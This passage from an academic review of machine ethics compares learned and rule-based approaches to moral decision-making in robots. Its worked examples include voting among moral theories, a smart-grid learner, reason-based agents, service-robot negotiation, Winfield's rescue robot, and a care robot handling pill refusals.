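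Averaging the scores, weighted by credence, can go wrong, as Ecoffet and Lehman show with the trolley problem. In this version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the agent can divert it towards one bystander. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on everyone's well-being, counts everyone who is harmed. Deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules, counts only the harm the agent causes.

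| | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −5 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |
| Deontology on a larger scale | −10 | 0 |
| Average with the first version of deontology | −1 | −2.5 |
| Average with the larger scale | −5.5 | −2.5 |

With equal credences, the agent diverts the trolley if deontology uses the smaller scale and does nothing if it uses the larger one, even though both scales rank the two actions in the same order. Multiplying all of deontology's scores by 10 is like switching from metres to decimetres, so it should not affect whether five people are harmed. But no fact about the theories determines how many points a broken duty is worth compared with an injured person.

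Ecoffet and Lehman therefore want a theory's influence to depend on its credence alone, and they tried two voting rules that aim at this.

In *Nash voting*, a separate learning program represents each moral theory. Every program gets the same budget of votes, which it can cast for or against any action at any step. The agent multiplies each program's votes by the credence assigned to its theory and takes the action with the highest total. The programs train against each other, ideally until none could do better by voting differently.

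Under this rule, the agent's choice may not depend on how much is at stake. When the agent faced a single trolley problem, each program spent its whole budget on its favourite action, so the theory with the higher credence won however many people were on the track. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, with an unknown number of people in the second, the programs learned to save votes if little was at stake in the first.

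In *variance voting*, the programs can't vote tactically. The agent divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread, then weights the results by credence and adds them up. Multiplying a theory's scores by 10 also multiplies their standard deviation by 10, so the total stays the same.

A trolley problem shows the difference between the rules. The agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. The table below gives a simplified calculation for six people on the track and equal credences. It treats the problem as a single choice and measures the spread over cases with 1 to 10 people on the track, the range in the experiments, which gives about 2.3 for utilitarianism and 1.7 for deontology.

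| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Utilitarian, rescaled | Deontological, rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −0.4 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| Divert towards two people | −2 | −1 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Do nothing | −6 | 0 | −2.6 | 0 | −1.3 |

In the experiments, variance voting chose to divert the trolley whenever the credences in the two theories were fairly close, even though neither theory ranks that option first. Nash voting almost never chose this compromise.

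Variance voting can't find every compromise, though. Once the spreads of the theories' scores are fixed, it is a weighted sum of those scores. If one theory scored actions only by the patient's health and another only by her autonomy, the agent would insist or give in but never choose the compromise of a single explanation.

The voting method is also sensitive to options that neither theory would ever recommend. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that harms a large number of people and scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. It increases the spread of the utilitarian scores far more than that of the deontological ones, which weakens the utilitarian vote on every other action. Under the same simplifying assumptions as before, an agent with equal credences diverts the trolley towards one bystander if doing so saves at least 7 people, or at least 33 when the doomsday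 action is available. In the experiments, adding this action also led the agent to do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley.

Removing the doomsday action would fix this example, but Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that a fix of this kind works in general. They cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. It shows that a voting rule without an element of chance can't meet all of these conditions:

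- No single theory always decides the outcome.
- If every theory prefers one action to another, the agent doesn't take the worse one.
- Adding an option that the agent doesn't choose leaves its choice unchanged.

Variance voting violates the third condition. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but have not proved, that Nash voting violates the second. Choosing a theory at random each time would avoid the theorem but create a worse problem. A theory with a credence of 0.1% would sometimes determine the agent's action, and if that theory favoured the doomsday action, the agent would eventually take it.

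The way designers count theories can change the agent's decision. In a voting scheme that Ecoffet and Lehman rejected, each theory's budget depended on its credence, and a vote's strength was the square root of the budget spent on it. Deontology, with a credence of 40%, lost to utilitarianism, with 60%, by 0.63 to 0.77. When Ecoffet and Lehman split deontology into two variants with 20% each, the variants won with a combined 0.89, although both recommended the same action as before. They avoided this problem by giving every theory an equal budget and weighting its votes by its credence.

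The experiments used small grid worlds, with one training run for each version, so they illustrate how the rules behave but don't show that the rules would work in a hospital. Because Ecoffet and Lehman trained their agents under many different credences, a designer could change the credences later without retraining the agent. A care home, for example, could update them after each survey of its residents.

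### Adapting to a changing reward

People's moral views change, and a robot that stays in use for years may have to change with them. Chaput and colleagues designed two learning algorithms, QSOM and QDSOM, that keep adapting when the reward changes, and tested them on a simulated *smart grid*, a neighbourhood where homes, offices and a school can store, share and trade electricity. A learning agent controls each building.

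QSOM avoids listing every possible amount of electricity by storing a small number of typical situations and actions, which it adjusts as it learns.

1. The agent receives 11 readings, including the hour and the charge in its own battery, and finds the most similar of 144 stored situations.
2. A table contains an estimate of the long-term reward for each of nine stored actions in each situation, or 1,296 estimates in total. The agent chooses an action at random, but is more likely to choose one with a high estimate.
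3. Each action consists of six numbers, such as how much electricity to use and how much to sell. The agent changes these numbers slightly and carries out the result.
4. If the result is better than the estimate, the agent moves the stored action towards the version it has just tried. It then updates the table and the stored situations.

Learning programs usually reduce the size of their adjustments over time so that their behaviour settles. QSOM's adjustments stay the same size, which lets the agent respond to a new reward at any time. QDSOM works similarly, but adjusts its stored situations and actions more when they fit the latest data badly.

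Chaput and colleagues wrote rewards for three goals: avoiding over-consumption, spreading comfort fairly across the neighbourhood, and keeping the agent's own building comfortable. In the hardest test, the reward measured only over-consumption for the first 2,000 steps. It then averaged over-consumption and fairness, and after 6,000 steps it averaged all three. The table gives mean scores from ten runs, where higher is better. DDPG and MADDPG are widely used algorithms for similar problems.

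| Neighbourhood | QSOM | QDSOM | DDPG | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 buildings, same demand every day | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 100 buildings, same demand every day | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 26 buildings, seasonal demand | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 100 buildings, seasonal demand | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

QSOM performed best in all four neighbourhoods, and it did about as well with several goals as with one. In the largest seasonal neighbourhood, it scored 0.80 when only over-consumption counted and 0.83 when the goals changed twice. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, partly because fairness was easy to achieve and may have raised the average. But they don't suggest that learning breaks down when there are more goals.

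Adding goals improved the specification in one respect. An agent rewarded only for avoiding over-consumption could succeed by using no electricity, and an agent rewarded only for comfort could succeed by using as much as possible. Rewarding both rules out these trivial solutions.

The averages could still hide a neglected goal. In the last phase, an agent that scored 1 for over-consumption, 1 for fairness and 0.67 for comfort would average 0.89, the same as an agent that scored 0.89 on all three. The scores also cover whole runs, so they don't show how far performance fell after each change or how long it took to recover. Chaput and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the algorithms on other problems and that QSOM's advantage may depend on features of this one.

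The researchers also decided what changed, when it changed and how much each goal counted. This is a sensible way to test adaptation, but in real life somebody would have to notice that moral views had changed, for example that residents now cared more about fairness, and rewrite the reward. Until then, QSOM would keep pursuing the old priorities.

### Learning from corrections

A robot could also learn its priorities from someone who explains what it did wrong. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes agents that learn reasons from such corrections. In this system, a reason is a rule that links a fact to an obligation, such as "if someone is in the water, rescue them". The rule is a *default*, meaning it applies unless a stronger reason overrides it. Dargasz takes this approach from the philosopher John Horty, who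 developed a logic of reasons.

Her main example is an agent that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. People on the bridge may fall into the water, and the agent can knock someone off by colliding with them. It could learn what to do as follows:

1. At first the agent has no moral rules. Someone falls into the water, and the agent continues with its delivery.
2. A *moral judge*, for example a group of people with a stake in the system, tells the agent that it had a reason to rescue the person. The agent adds the rule.
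3. After another correction, it adds a rule against pushing people off the bridge.
4. Later, someone is drowning and another person on the bridge is blocking the way. The agent can't obey both rules, and the judge's feedback teaches it which one comes first.
5. The agent stores this priority and applies it whenever the same two reasons conflict.

Separate parts of the system then make sure the agent meets its obligations. A shield, which blocks forbidden actions before they happen, can prevent the agent from pushing anyone. Rescuing someone takes a sequence of actions, so the agent learns to do this through reinforcement learning.

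The priorities are ranked without numbers, so the designers don't have to decide how many points a rescue is worth. The same ranking applies if the bridge is longer or the river is somewhere else, since the relevant facts are the same. A learned reward total could depend on such details.

A priority order without numbers ignores probabilities. If rescue comes first, the agent will push someone off the bridge even when the drowning person has only a 5% chance of surviving. Dargasz discusses this neglect of consequences and their probabilities as an objection to her framework. A judge could correct the agent by adding a new fact, such as "the rescue is unlikely to succeed", but somebody would have to decide what probability counts as unlikely. Likewise, a judge who wants a care robot to accept the refusal of a vitamin pill but keep asking about insulin would have to add a fact about the risk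 of missing the dose.

Dargasz's first experiments used a simulated bridge, and a rule-based program served as the moral judge. The agent learned reasons and priorities from the program's feedback and acted on the obligations it derived from them. This shows that the learning process works when the feedback is consistent. The experiments didn't test what happens when judges disagree with each other or correct an action without giving the reason, as human judges may. Dargasz also compared her agent with one trained by a popular alternative that, like ethical embedding, builds ethical environments from several rewards. She reports promising results for her approach, along with limitations of the design and the prototype.

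She chose reasons partly because rewards tend to fit *consequentialism*, the view that only the consequences of an action make it right or wrong. They don't have to, since Ecoffet and Lehman's deontological theory also uses scores but penalises only harm that the agent causes. A stronger argument for reasons is that people can read them. If the robot ignores a refusal, a nurse can look up which reason it put first and correct that priority. This advantage comes from the agent's explicit rules, so the agent is better evidence for hybrid designs than for purely bottom-up ones.

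### Negotiating between users

A service robot in a shopping centre is guiding Alice, who has a small child with her and urgently needs a toilet. Bob, an elderly man, interrupts to ask the way to the pharmacy. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding whom the robot should serve. Both users have already used an app to tell the robot, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much precedence they think different groups deserve.

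| Give precedence to | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| Disabled people | 2 | 3 |
| People in urgent need | 3 | 3 |
| People with health conditions | 5 | 3 |
| People anxious in crowds | 3 | 1 |

These ranks apply to everyone, so Alice's 4 for people with a small child counts for any parent, not just for her. The robot then negotiates with itself on behalf of both users. It takes turns making an offer for one of them, the sender, and evaluating it for the other, the receiver. An offer contains the sender's request and some of the sender's conditions, with one more condition each round. The robot evaluates it with this utility function:

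U = receiver's ranks for the conditions in the offer − receiver's ranks for all of the receiver's own conditions

If U is above 0, the receiver's own values favour the sender, and the robot accepts the offer. Otherwise the roles switch and the robot makes a counter-offer.

Because Bob is interrupting, the robot starts with his offer, which mentions that he is elderly. Alice ranks elderly people at 2 and her own conditions, a child and an urgent need, at 4 and 3, so U is 2 − (4 + 3) = −5 and the robot rejects the offer. It then makes an offer for Alice that mentions her child. Bob ranks people with a small child at 5 and elderly people at 4, so U is 5 − 4 = 1. By Bob's own values Alice should go first, and the robot continues to guide her.

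The method avoids comparing scales between people because each calculation uses only one person's ranks. Alice would gain nothing by doubling all of hers. But the method assumes that the ranks of different conditions can be added. By Alice's ranks, someone who is elderly, disabled and anxious in crowds scores 7 and goes ahead of someone with a health condition, who scores 5. Each condition is either true or false, so a mild health condition counts as much as a severe one.

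If the negotiation ends without an agreement, the robot uses a built-in rule, such as first come, first served. Legal requirements and emergencies can override the negotiation at any point.

Users could exploit this fallback. Suppose the robot is serving Bob when Alice interrupts, and Bob has ranked elderly people at 5 and everyone else at 1. Alice's two conditions score only 2 by his ranks, against 5 for his own, so the robot won't accept her offer on his behalf. It won't accept his offer on hers either, and he keeps the robot because he was there first. With honest ranks, he would have given way. Reichert and colleagues propose verifying some claims, for example by scanning the boarding pass of someone who says they are about to miss a flight. But scanning a pass wouldn't show whether Bob's ranks are sincere, and the researchers leave fully strategic behaviour to future work.

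To evaluate the method, Reichert and colleagues invented ten users and tested all 45 pairs. In each pair, each user interrupted the other once, which gave 90 cases. The robot's decision matched the expected one every time. The researchers had worked out the expected decisions from the same profiles, so the result shows that the program follows its rules correctly. It isn't evidence that real people would accept the decisions.

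They also report that the outcome for each pair was the same whichever user interrupted. If this means the robot always served the same person, first come, first served can't have settled any of the 90 cases, because it would have favoured a different person when the users swapped roles. The test would then have contained no deadlocks, which are the hardest conflicts for the method.

The robot usually took 1 to 1.6 seconds to decide, including about a second to load the interrupting user's data. That is fast enough for a shopping centre. The system also deletes a user's data once it no longer needs them, and doesn't reveal one user's conditions to the other.

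Reichert and colleagues suggest handling three or more users through several two-person negotiations. They haven't yet decided how to combine the results, for instance when two people who interrupt agree on who should go next but the current user disagrees with both. The robot also didn't learn anything in their tests. The team wrote the ten users' profiles by hand and generated the profiles for the speed tests automatically, with random ranks. Profiles could instead come from user feedback, and the method would then combine learned preferences with a fixed procedure for resolving conflicts.

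### How representative the tests are

Apart from self-negotiation, these methods belong to a field that Vishwanath and colleagues surveyed up to the start of 2024. Their search produced 605 results, which they narrowed down to 48 papers according to their account of the selection, or 62 according to their introduction. They sorted the papers with practical examples by type of test:

| Type of test | Papers |
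|---|---|
| Planning movements when goals or values conflict | 10 |
| Sharing resources fairly | 7 |
| Abstract worlds with forbidden or preferred states | 6 |
| Fairly sophisticated simulations | 2 |
| Other | 10 |

The two sophisticated simulations model financial markets and a smart grid, the latter in earlier work by Chaput and others. The energy task for QSOM is therefore unusually realistic for the field, while the trolley problems and the public civility game are typical. In two papers, researchers trained agents to play a "vegan" version of Pac-Man, in which eating the ghosts is wrong. Vishwanath and colleagues often found it hard to see the abstract worlds as being about ethics in particular, because similar tests would suit any agent that has to avoid certain states.

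Research teams rarely used the same tests, and they usually compared their agents with agents that had no ethical component. Chaput and colleagues, for example, compared QSOM with DDPG and MADDPG. This kind of comparison can show that an algorithm learns a given reward well, but not that it handles moral conflicts better than another ethical method. Dargasz's comparison with a rival ethical method is therefore unusual and useful.

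Most papers also don't state whose ethics the agent is supposed to learn. Vishwanath and colleagues could identify the source in only 14 papers. In those, the ethics came from the designers, the users, experts who gave demonstrations, or people who worked with the agent. They urge researchers to report the source, because later teams may otherwise build on the same assumptions without noticing them.

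The table below compares the five approaches on these points and on what an agent would do in a conflict its designers had not foreseen. The last column is inferred from how each method works, because the tests mostly covered conflicts the researchers had planned.

| Method | Source of priorities | Environment tested | Behaviour in an unforeseen conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical embedding | Ethical reward written by designers | Public civility game | Follows the existing ethical reward, even if it omits what matters |
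| Voting among theories | Credences from designers or a survey, and a score for each action | Trolley problems in grid worlds | Votes as usual, provided that each theory can score the new actions |
| QSOM and QDSOM | Reward written by researchers, who also planned its changes | Simulated electricity grid | Pursues the current reward until someone changes it |
| Reason-based agents | Corrections from a moral judge, played by a program in the tests | Simulated bridge | Ignores facts that no rule mentions until the judge corrects it |
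| Self-negotiation | Users' ranks for a list of conditions chosen by designers | Simulated service robot with two users | Ignores conditions that aren't on the list, and serves whoever came first if there is no agreement |

Suppose the patient's daughter is staying the night and finds the reminders distressing, which the robot's designers hadn't anticipated. A robot built with any of the five methods would carry on as if she weren't there. A reason-based robot would be the easiest to correct, because the judge could add a single rule about visitors. With ethical embedding, the designers would have to revise the ethical reward, calculate a new weight and retrain the robot.

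*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes another system by Chaput that can detect some of these cases. The system sorts moral dilemmas into categories, and when it meets a category it doesn't know, it asks the user what to do. The user's answer supplies the missing priority, so nobody has to foresee the conflict. In the patient's room, though, the robot would have two people to ask, and if they disagreed, it would need something like Reichert and colleagues' negotiation to choose between their answers.

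## Whether explicit rules do better

In every learning method that handled several moral goals, people had to set the priority between them. Step 5 of the argument treats this as a failure of bottom-up methods, which is fair only if a robot with programmed moral rules needs no such help or makes better use of it.

### A rescue robot that hesitated

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) tested a small wheeled robot, A, with an explicit rule for rescuing others. A had to cross an arena without entering a "hole", a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. A second robot, H, stood in for a person and drove straight towards the hole, which it could not detect.

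A's controller included a *consequence engine*, a simulation of the robots and the arena. Twice a second, it simulated about 30 possible actions up to ten seconds ahead and estimated the danger to each robot. Winfield and colleagues explain the principle with four actions, rating danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| A's action | Danger to A | Danger to H | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 | H falls in |
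| Go straight on | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | H falls in |

If H is equally safe whatever A does, the rule selects an action that is safe for A. Otherwise, it selects the action least dangerous to H. Here A turns right, even though that would cause a collision. In the real trials, A rescued H in every run. A near miss was enough, because H's own obstacle avoidance steered H away from the hole.

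The experimenters then added a third robot, H2, and started H and H2 at equal distances from the hole. Winfield (2014) gives the counts for 33 runs in a blog post with the same title.

| Robots rescued | Runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

These counts match the paper, which reports at least one rescue in about 58% of runs. In the 14 failures, A had enough time to save one robot. The videos show that it started towards one, detected the danger to the other and changed direction, until it was too late to save either. Across all runs, it saved 22 robots out of 66. If it had always continued towards the first robot, it would have saved at least 33.

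The rule didn't cover cases where H and H2 were in equal danger. The consequence engine also started afresh every half second, so small changes in the robots' positions could probably reverse the previous choice. Winfield and colleagues considered adding a tie-breaking rule but left it out, because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis rather than an engineering one.

But this was an easy conflict. Almost anyone would rather save either robot than lose both, so A could have tossed a coin and stuck to the result. A reader of Winfield's post pointed out that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots do this in *The Robots of Dawn*. The choice would be harder if one of the two were a child, or if A could either save one for certain or take a chance on saving both.

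No learning robot attempted the same task, so the trials can't show which approach works better. But a robot that earned 1 point per rescue would earn nothing by hesitating and at least 1 by committing, so with enough practice it would probably learn to commit. Trial and error can sometimes fill a gap that programmers have left in a rule.

### What people can check in a rule

Defenders of top-down design say it lets people predict what the machine will do and find out how it reached a decision. Both claims are plausible for A's rule, since anyone who reads it can see that it puts a human's safety before the robot's and has no instruction for ties. By contrast, nobody could tell from the CoinRun agents' training score that they had learned to run to the right.

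A written rule also allows for mathematical proof. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rewrote the consequence engine so that software could check it. The original robot had added up weighted scores for reaching its goal and avoiding danger. The new version uses a strict order:

1. List the types of individual in order of priority, here humans and then robots.
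2. Give each possible outcome a number for its severity.
3. Keep only the actions with the lowest total severity for humans.
4. Among those, keep the actions with the lowest total severity for robots.

Dennis and colleagues then used *model checking*, in which a program examines every possible run of another program. This can prove results that no number of ordinary trials could establish. In one test, the engine chose among four abstract actions. Each could have any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, a robot in the hole, a human in a collision or a robot in a collision. The check covered all 65,536 cases and proved that the engine selects an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if every other action would do so too.

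*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes another test based on Asimov's laws. The robot chooses between two or three tasks, and the test environment specifies which task is better under each law. The test can check whether the robot applies the ranking of the laws correctly, but not whether it could recognise for itself which task keeps a person safer.

A second test by Dennis and colleagues shows that a robot can apply a proven rule correctly and still fail to protect someone. They put a robot and two simulated humans on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. The first human never fell in, but the second fell in with a probability of about 72%. The robot first moved to a far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, which put the hole between it and the second human. It had followed its priorities but looked only one action ahead. The grid was too crude for the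 72% to predict what real robots would do.

Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people have already settled the priorities. It also can't express exceptions, such as letting a robot move slightly too close to a person to avoid its own destruction. It doesn't allow for context either, so they think it is too simple for conflicts between privacy and reporting in the home.

A robot whose rules people can read may still be unable to explain its decisions. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield writes that robot A cannot justify its decisions afterwards. A resident who wanted to know why such a robot had ignored her would need someone who understood the code to explain.

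A readable rule is also easy to change for the worse. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes a later humanoid robot whose designers expressed Asimov's laws as penalties, with the largest for breaking the first law. In a related experiment, a robot watched a person choose between two buttons and waved its arms if she moved toward the wrong one. The experimenters made the robot competitive by changing a single line of its code, and aggressive by changing it again.

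Another objection, inspired by the philosopher Julia Annas, is that making moral decisions is not like following a technical manual. Defenders of rules can reply that a manual is good enough where the right answer is fairly uncontroversial, and that people should make the difficult decisions themselves. Where principles conflict, designers could weight them using their own considered judgement. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought people have to judge which duty is weightier, and it would be odd to demand more certainty of a machine. This defence is sensible, but the weights would still come from people, as they do in a learning robot's reward.

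### Planning under several moral theories

Designers can use explicit rules without choosing a single moral theory. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) built a planner that considers several theories when the outcome of an action is uncertain. Stakeholders, such as the system's owners, its regulators and the people it affects, rank the theories and may rank some equally.

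The planner uses a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who proposed judging a decision by imagining how one would look back on it from each possible outcome. A theory objects to an outcome if two things are true:

- Another plan could have led to a better outcome, according to that theory.
- The other plan was already the better choice by that theory before anyone knew the outcome.

If a company takes a reasonable chance on researching a life-saving drug and the research fails, there is no objection. The planner adds up the probabilities of outcomes that are objectionable under each theory and chooses the plan with the lowest total.

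Kolker and colleagues' main example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have her permission to take it. In the simple version, a new supply arrives in two hours, and Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each hour he waits. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 60% chance that both survive, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die. The following calculation compares only waiting the full two hours with taking the insulin at once.

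| | Wait | Take the insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| Probability that a theory concerned only with deaths objects | 0.84 | 0 |
| Probability that a theory forbidding theft objects | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 0.84 | 1 |

Hal should wait if the theories rank equally or if the ban on theft ranks first. If the theory about deaths ranks first, he should take the insulin, because the planner ignores an objection when the plan is better according to a higher-ranked theory.

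This total measures how likely an objection is, not how serious it is. Under equal ranking, the certain theft would count for more than even a 99% chance that waiting would kill Hal. The result also depends on how designers count theories. If they entered the theory about deaths twice, under two names, waiting would score 1.68 and the planner would recommend theft. Ecoffet and Lehman ran into a similar problem when they split deontology into two variants.

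Kolker and colleagues also tested the planner on a longer version of the case, with a chance of arrest and the option of leaving Carla some money. They tried seven combinations of theories, costs and rankings, and each took less than a tenth of a second. When concern for Carla ranked above concern for Hal, the chosen plan put her at no risk. When the two ranked equally or Hal ranked first, the plan put Carla at some risk to improve Hal's chances. Adding an equally ranked ban on theft raised the total from 0.109 to 0.237, but the plan still involved stealing.

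Unlike a single reward, the total usefully shows how much objection remains after the planner chooses. But the planner doesn't supply the ranking, and the tests cover only variations on one dilemma. The researchers also had to specify every possible event and its probability.

### Knowing which facts matter

A robot in a home doesn't start with a list of relevant facts. The *frame problem* is the difficulty of knowing which facts and effects are relevant to a decision. Suppose a care robot has the rule "do not harm the patient" and is about to open a window to air her room. The cold outside, her cough and the chance that her cat might jump out are all relevant, but the colour of the curtains is not. A person usually ignores the curtains without thinking, but a program needs some way to leave them out. If it checks every fact, it may never finish, and if it checks only a few, it may miss the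 cough. Adding rules about relevance would not solve the problem, because the robot would also need to know which of those rules were relevant.

Wallach and colleagues argue that every top-down theory faces some version of this problem. To apply one, a robot needs to know about human psychology and the effects of its actions, and to estimate whether it has enough information at the start. Utilitarianism, for example, requires it to foresee the consequences of every option and compare how they affect everyone involved.

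Winfield's robot avoided the frame problem because its designers had solved it in advance. They gave the simulation the position of the hole, and their program could not respond to changes in the arena. The simulation also assumed that H would keep going in a straight line, although frequent updates corrected the resulting errors. A nurse's evening round has no such fixed list of objects and movements.

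Learning offers a partial solution. A robot that has seen many patients shiver beside open windows may learn to respond to cold air without a rule about it. But *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs*, by Song and Yeung, argues that learning has a similar limit, because a feature missing from the training data may matter morally in a later case. Learners can also pick out the wrong feature, as the robots did when they looked for a bowl instead of a cup. The frame problem is therefore a reason to combine rules with learning, but not to expect either to be enough.

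### Hybrids on paper and in practice

The LIDA model is one proposal for combining them. An agent built on it selects an action in every *cognitive cycle*, of which there may be five to ten a second. Wallach and colleagues base the model on a psychological theory called global workspace theory:

1. Several processes make sense of what the agent perceives.
2. Groups of these processes compete for attention.
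3. The model broadcasts the contents of the winning group to all the other processes.
4. The broadcast activates processes that help to select an action.

The agent may need only one cycle in a familiar situation. For example, it could stop at once when a patient pulls her hand away, because it has learned to. A difficult decision takes many cycles, during which the agent can consider rules and principles. The agent strengthens behaviours that succeed and weakens those that fail, and a failure can also prompt it to re-examine how it chose.

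A rule affects a decision only if something activates it and brings it to attention. The rule "respect a refusal" doesn't help if the agent is attending only to the unopened pillbox. Wallach and colleagues therefore treat the activation of rules as something the model has to account for. They also ask whether sequences of single-cycle choices can explain complex decisions. Such a sequence can fail, as it did when Winfield's robot made a sensible choice every half second but saved nobody.

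When Wallach and colleagues described this design, nobody had completed a system with the general intelligence they thought it would need. They described the moral programs of the time, including Guarini's network and an early system by the Andersons, as rudimentary.

Song and Yeung's design instead uses explicit rules to make the moral decision and machine learning only to estimate the quantities those rules need. They want to avoid systems that learn the priorities between duties, because people couldn't see how such a system had set those priorities, and it might copy the prejudices in its training data.

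A rule that minimises expected harm requires an estimate of the chance that the motionless man in the armchair has collapsed. A *maximin* rule, which avoids the worst possible outcome, doesn't use that estimate, so the robot would call a nurse even if the chance were one in a million. The economist John Harsanyi objected that anyone who strictly followed maximin would never leave the house. Machine learning could improve the estimate, but it wouldn't show which rule to use.

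*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) criticises earlier attempts to combine moral theories, including Song and Yeung's, for applying only one theory to each decision. Yaacov's example is an elderly man with severe cognitive impairment who physically resists essential treatment. Yaacov thinks a robot should combine light sedation with gentle guidance and reassurance, which he says emerges only when several moral perspectives adjust to one another. He proposes a slow system that weighs arguments in ordinary language and trains a faster one for urgent situations. Both would work within universal moral limits, and the slow system would learn how much weight to give local considerations.

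The criticism doesn't apply to every system that uses several theories, since Kolker and colleagues' planner counts objections from all the theories that rank equally. Yaacov's proposal is a conceptual framework, and he describes the response to the resisting patient without showing that a machine could produce it. The machine would also need to learn the local weights from someone.

The hybrids researchers have built are much narrower. They include the Andersons' pill-reminder robot, which applies a principle learned from cases, and Dargasz's simulated agent, which learns explicit reasons from corrections. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two projects that had put moral principles into physical robots, the Andersons' and Winfield's. There is therefore very little evidence about which design works best outside simulation.

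### Whether an "ought" can come from facts

Boyles (2024), in *Can't Bottom-up Artificial Moral Agents Make Moral Judgements?*, raises a deeper objection to learning. He relies on the philosopher David Hume's point that statements about what ought to be the case don't follow from statements about what is the case. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A bottom-up agent acquires its moral ideas only by collecting data from its surroundings.
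2. These data are facts.
3. No moral conclusion follows from facts alone.
4. So the agent's apparent moral judgements have no proper basis.

For example, a robot may observe on a thousand evenings that a nurse stops reminding patients after they refuse, but this does not show that she was right to stop.

One reply is that a robot's data can include human judgements. A nurse who tells the robot "you should not have woken him" is expressing a value as well as giving it information. Boyles answers that a robot that adopts accepted norms has still learned only a fact, namely what the people around it approve of. A robot could learn the norms of a home that ignores refusals as easily as those of a home that respects them.

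Stenseke presents a related disagreement as a dialogue. A builder claims that a language model can learn what words mean from the patterns in human text. A sceptic replies that morality also requires knowing what pain feels like. The builder then suggests giving a machine a camera, damage sensors and mechanical fists, so that it can learn what happens when it punches people. Such a machine might well learn that punches cause injuries and provoke retaliation, but it would also need the premise that other people's injuries matter before it could conclude that it ought not to punch anyone.

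Designers can supply that premise. When they reward a robot for following a nurse's corrections, they assume that it ought to do what she judges right. The LIDA paper's definition of a bottom-up design allows this. The observations of many real systems may be facts, but the choice of reward already contains an "ought", so the first premise of Boyles's argument is false of those systems.

Boyles could respond that the moral judgement then belongs to the designers. That may be true, but it matters less for judging the robot's conduct. A care robot that accepts a reasonable refusal has behaved acceptably, whether or not its policy counts as its own moral judgement.

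The objection applies to programmed rules too. Boyles had already made the same argument about top-down agents in 2022. Such an agent has a model of the world, which contains facts, and a utility function, which ranks possible outcomes. The facts don't justify the ranking, so the programmer still has to explain why the agent should follow utilitarianism rather than Confucian ethics or the ethics of care. Boyles leaves hybrid agents for later research, but combining learned and programmed parts wouldn't obviously remove the need for a justification.

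### Whose values a robot should learn

If the "ought" comes from people, designers need to decide which people. Boyles discusses three questions that Seth Baum raised about building an AI system's ethics from the views of a society:

- Standing: whose views count? Children, animals and people with antisocial personalities are all difficult cases.
- Measurement: how should designers find out what those views are? Votes, purchases and interviews can give different answers.
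- Aggregation: how should designers combine the views into one set of values?

Suppose a care home asks nine people what a robot should do when a resident refuses a pill.

| Group | People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives | 4 | Insist | Explain once | Drop the subject |
| Residents | 3 | Drop the subject | Explain once | Insist |
| Nurses | 2 | Explain once | Drop the subject | Insist |

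If only the residents have standing, the robot should drop the subject. If everyone has standing and the option with the most first choices wins, the robot should insist, since that option gets four votes and the others get three and two. If the winner must beat each of the other options in a two-way vote, the robot should explain once, because explaining beats insisting by five to four and dropping the subject by six to three. How designers measure preferences can also change the result. If they watched the residents instead of asking them, they might see most of them take the pill after the third reminder and wrongly record that they don't mind.

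Boyles argues that a bottom-up agent could not answer Baum's questions without already making value judgements, which is a good reason not to leave the answers to the robot. Designers can answer them instead, though Baum warns that they will find it hard not to impose their own views. A rule-based design raises the same questions. Before anyone can use Kolker and colleagues' planner in a care home, someone has to decide whose ranking of moral theories counts, how to obtain it, and what to do if the residents and the regulator disagree.

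### Starting from what people do

Stenseke argues for developing moral machines from the bottom up. He criticises designers who program a moral theory without considering the mental abilities and computing resources needed to apply it. Programmers can interpret even a single theory in several ways and turn each interpretation into different code. He recommends paying close attention to the human practice in which a machine will operate, including the parts that have little to do with morality.

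For the pill-reminder robot, that would mean studying how nurses respond to refusals, when they call a doctor and how much time they have for each patient. Such a study could find relevant facts that a general theory omits. For example, if nurses often return half an hour later and find that the patient has changed her mind, the robot could also try again later instead of choosing between insisting and giving up.

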